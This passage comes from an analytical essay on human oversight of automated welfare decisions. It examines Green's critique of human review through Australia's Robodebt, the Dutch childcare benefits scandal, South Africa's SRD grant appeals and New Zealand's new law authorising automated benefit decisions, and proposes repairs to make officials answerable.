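Green wrote in 2022 that the vast majority of research showed that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably. That now looks too strong as a general claim, because the Colorado and Northampton trials suggest that child-protection staff can use a score well. But most bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overrode, and Italian and German professionals followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice. These varied results support Green's demand for evidence in each case more than his pessimism, since no agency can assume that its own reviewers will do well.

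Amsterdam came close to testing Green's proposal. The city piloted its Smart Check model and abandoned it after seeing the results, which is the kind of outcome Green hopes such tests will produce. The pilot fell short on public approval because councillors learned of it late.

Approval by elected politicians also protects people less than Green suggests. Australia's cabinet approved Robodebt, and the Dutch parliament demanded the harsh anti-fraud measures that later ruined families. Politicians who want savings or a crackdown may approve a system because it is severe. Green's first stage would help only if someone outside the agency checked the written justification, including its legal basis.

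### What a hearing can offer

Individual review is worth keeping for more than accuracy. A person who loses her income is owed a reason she can dispute, and she may know something that no database contains. For instance, a payroll record can show wages that a bankrupt employer never paid, and only she can say so. Someone must therefore be obliged to listen to her and reply.

Such a hearing can be worthwhile even if reviewers do not improve average accuracy. An algorithm that is right in 95% of cases is still wrong in the other 5%, and its average accuracy does not help the people in those cases. Hearings also help an agency find faults in the system. If forty claimants report unpaid wages from the same employer, an official who hears them can flag a problem that a statistical test might miss.

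Green partly accepts this, agreeing that decisions requiring ethical and contextual judgement need a human. He also fairly objects that review on request comes after the harm and only for those who ask. An agency can mostly meet this objection by automatically offering a hearing before it stops payments. The case for a hearing is strongest when a decision is about to hurt someone who disputes it. It provides much less support for having officials approve hundreds of flags a week without speaking to anybody.

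### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, removed checks of this kind. The welfare department had long compared the income people reported with their annual tax records. When the figures differed, an official usually investigated, asking the employer for payslips if necessary. Under Robodebt, the department sent the person a letter instead. If she did not reply, or could not find payslips that were sometimes years old, the department divided her annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the result.

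Suppose a shop worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while claiming. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her earnings come to A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The department would then bill her for benefits she had been entitled to, even though the law required it to use her actual income in each fortnight.

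Ministers set the objective of saving more than A$1 billion, and the department chose the method. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, which was possible only because officials no longer investigated each one. Success was measured by the money recovered, regardless of whether people owed it.

Several people could have stopped the scheme. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention this. The royal commission that reported in 2023 found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister at the time of the proposal, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors in 2017 that the department was raising false debts. The ombudsman investigated that year, but the commission found that officials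 had misled his office. Tribunal members cancelled individual debts because averaging did not prove them. The department neither appealed these decisions, which were not public, nor changed its method.

A court case brought by Deanna Amato, a claimant, ended the practice in November 2019, when the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. The government later repaid about A$750 million and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, then a further A$475 million. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the code of conduct, but it could not punish those who had left. The national anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in 2025.

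### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked claims later. From 2013 a model scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no information about why the model had scored an application as high-risk.

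An official in that position knew only that the computer had flagged the family as suspicious. She could not discount the applicant's nationality because she did not know that it had contributed to the flag. She could ask for more documents, and she would often find something missing because the scheme was complicated and had many forms.

A separate rule made the consequences severe. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 might have to repay all of it. Even a reviewer's correct finding that a payment was missing could therefore ruin the family.

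Parliament and ministers had set the objective by demanding tougher action after news reports in 2013 that Bulgarian gangs were defrauding the benefits system. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, advised that the authority had acted unlawfully towards a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors set the advice aside. The national ombudsman criticised the handling of the same case that year. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019 and later acknowledged that it should have changed course sooner.

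A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the courts had all failed. The cabinet resigned a month later, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte went on to lead the next one. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million, but the money stayed within the state. The government has offered at least €30,000 to each of the tens of thousands of parents it recognises as victims.

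Restoring human checks would have prevented many of Robodebt's false debts, because an official with the payslips could have seen that the average was wrong. It would have helped the Dutch parents much less. The officials reviewing their cases needed to know why the model had chosen each one, and they needed the authority to reclaim €500 instead of €10,000, which only parliament or the courts could give them.

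### Who takes the blame

Blame for an automated system's failure can wrongly fall on the human closest to it, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Early accounts blamed the operators for misreading the situation.

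Green describes a case in Detroit that closely fits this idea, in which police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" work and said that the detective and his commander had been disciplined. The detective should have checked the match, but the chief had decided that his officers would use a system that, by his own admission, was wrong 96% of the time.

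Elish's idea explains what can happen to a reviewer after a visible accident, but it fits the two welfare scandals less well, in which governments denied their errors for years. Most Robodebt debts had no reviewer to blame, and the Dutch state did not single out the officials who had reviewed the files. For years the authorities blamed the claimants instead, treating them as debtors or fraudsters who had to prove otherwise. When the schemes collapsed, responsibility was spread over so many ministers, officials and judges that few of them suffered lasting consequences.

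### Finding hazards before the harm

The Dutch scandal is one reason that de Troya and colleagues examined Avola, the rule engine that caseworkers use to assess welfare applications. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from industrial safety that treats an accident as a failure of control rather than one person's mistake. In this method, everyone with influence over a process, from the caseworker to the city council, gives instructions and needs information about the results. Analysts draw these links and look for instructions that could do harm and information that never arrives.

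The city's public algorithm register already listed Avola as high-risk and described the data and laws the tool applied, the caseworker's discretion and the complaints procedure. With the participants' help, the researchers identified hazards they could not have found from the register alone, including wrongful refusals, gradual deterioration of the tool, and claimants' inability to contest wrong decisions. A contractor built Avola, a manager commissions changes to it and legal experts check its rules, so several people could miss an error in the code before it reached the caseworker who signs the decision.

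The participants in the analysis included staff who govern the tool but not its developers, and ombudsmen and civil society groups represented claimants. The analysis can show where control might fail but not how often it does. It is still more useful than a register entry because it directs attention to whether the information reaches anyone who could act on it. In Australia, ministers received savings figures, but the tribunal's findings went no further than the department.

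Avola also shows a gap in the law. The AI Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so a rule engine may fall outside Article 14. The averaging formula in Robodebt might have fallen outside it too.

### An appeal that cannot hear new evidence

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to adults with almost no income. Applicants apply online, and the welfare agency checks government databases and reviews their bank accounts every month. It refuses anyone whose income exceeds R624 a month. The income limit serves as the threshold and the definition of income as the target, although no predictive model is involved.

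Campaigners say that the definition counts too much money as income. In their High Court challenge, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), they complained that the bank check cannot distinguish income from other deposits and may count money twice as it moves within a household. If a woman's brother sends her R700 for their mother's medicine, the check could treat her as having too much income. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026) argue in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* that without human review the system misses the context of informal livelihoods. Under rules introduced in April 2022, the bank check prevailed if it conflicted with another database.

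An appeal should catch such mistakes, but the rules barred appellants from submitting new evidence, so the woman could not send her brother's message about the medicine. The government conceded in court that the procedure was too narrow. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal as state challenges* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the campaigners told the appeal judges that the databases had a 33% error rate and that 99% of appeals failed. If a third of appellants were eligible, about 33 in every 100 should have won, but only one did. Both figures come from one side of the case, and people who appeal may differ from other applicants. Still, a high failure rate would be expected if appeals repeat the original check on the same data.

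The appeal figures also leave out people who never applied. When the 2022 rules took effect, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The approval rate was 69% both before and after, so approvals fell in proportion to applications. (*Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (2026), an analysis published by allAfrica, gives 16 million as the number of people who first benefited, but that appears to be the number of applications.) Some of those who did not apply may have been ineligible, and others may have lacked a phone or internet access.

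In January 2025 the High Court ruled for the campaigners. The Institute for Economic Justice, one of the applicants, says in its statement *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) that the court found the online-only application and the flawed checks unlawful. The court also required the government to allow new evidence on appeal, according to the law firm Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025).

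The government took the case to the Supreme Court of Appeal, which heard it on 25 August 2026. The Treasury's lawyer defended the checks as a normal safeguard for public money and put the cost of the wider grant that campaigners want at R93 billion to R139 billion a year, according to allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*. A limited budget is a legitimate reason to pay fewer people, but a much weaker reason to let a bank check decide which eligible people go without, because Parliament could instead openly debate a lower income limit. The court had not ruled when officials briefed Parliament later in the year, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

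### New Zealand authorises automated benefit decisions

New Zealand, by contrast, has given its welfare ministry a general power to automate. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reports that the government rushed the bill through Parliament under urgency. It passed on 29 May and became law on 4 June, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) page. Most of it took effect on 1 July, and New Zealand Legislation's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* sets later dates for other parts, the last being 30 November for the provisions on medical evidence. In the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), the ministry announced its first system under the new Act, for reviewing benefits paid to people raising orphans and other children whose parents cannot support them.

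The government's argument is close to one corner of Green's table. The minister, Louise Upston, says in the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) that automation will handle only straightforward decisions that need no discretion, freeing staff to spend time with clients. The opposition Green Party's *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival* (2026) replies that a computer cannot weigh the effect of a refusal on a family, and cites Robodebt. The comparison with Robodebt is only partly fair, since New Zealand is not using a formula to invent income. But the law is worded much more broadly than the minister's promise, and lets the ministry approve a system to make "any decision" under the provisions the Act specifies.

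*Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), the Ministry of Social Development's account of the bill, shows where the ministry expects to use staff. If a beneficiary confirms that her details are correct, the system continues her benefit. If she reports no changes for three years in a row, a member of staff must consider whether to ask for more information. If she does not reply, the system suspends her benefit without any such check. The ministry therefore uses staff to look for overpayments but lets the system stop payments to someone who may be ill or may have moved house. It gives at least 20 working days' notice where practicable, and its standard requires substantial human involvement where it cannot sufficiently reduce a system's bias. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the general power.

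The risk had already become real under an earlier law that requires yearly reviews. People confirmed their circumstances on time, many of them on paper, but the ministry processed the forms too slowly and some people lost their payments, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits*. Upston and the prime minister had told Parliament that no main benefits were wrongly cut. When the error came to light, Upston said she expected the ministry to manage its workload. The ministry apologised and repaid the money, but could not say how many people the error had affected, because the details were in individual files.

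New Zealand has since extended automation. On 2 September 2026, the Ministry of Social Development issued an instrument that amended nine welfare programmes to match the new rules for children who turn 18.

### Making someone answerable

In the benefits office, the model flagged 480 correct claims. If an official wrongly stops one of them, each party may have a truthful answer. The official can say that the model recommended it and that she had twelve minutes. Her manager can say that the official makes the final decision. The minister can point to the agency's procedures, and the company that built the model can show that it is as accurate as promised.

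Responsibility for errors is unclear when nobody has stated which errors the office accepts. Without a published cost ratio, the minister can blame the official for every wrongful decision, and the official can blame the system. If the minister has approved such a ratio, she, not the official, answers for the needless investigations that follow from it. The official answers for overlooking evidence she could have found in the file, such as a bank statement that proved the claim correct. Her manager answers for whether she had time to read the file.

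Records and reasons make this division possible, but claimants also need a way to use them. Each of the four welfare cases suggests a repair.

| What failed | What would help |
|---|---|
| Australian tribunals cancelled debts, but the method stayed the same | Publish appeal decisions, and require the agency to appeal or apply them to similar cases |
| Dutch reviewers did not know why the model had chosen a family | Show the reasons for the flag to the official and the claimant |
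| South African appeals excluded new evidence | Let a different official decide again on all the evidence |
| New Zealand's ministry could not count its wrongful suspensions | Record every suspension centrally, with its cause and how long it lasted |

The Australian reform is probably the most important, because it lets one person's successful appeal protect people who never appealed. It also gives the agency a reason to find out whether a fault affects other cases. An agency that repeatedly loses the same argument should have to stop using the method until a court settles the question.

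None of this helps much if the claimant has no money while she waits. Suppose each of the 800 flagged claims is worth £100 a week and the 320 wrong ones should receive nothing. If the office keeps paying everyone for four more weeks, until an official has heard them, it pays £128,000 to people who are not entitled to it and £192,000 to the 480 who are. It can try to recover the overpayments later, but if it stops paying, a family that is entitled to the money may miss a month's rent and lose its home before the office repays it.
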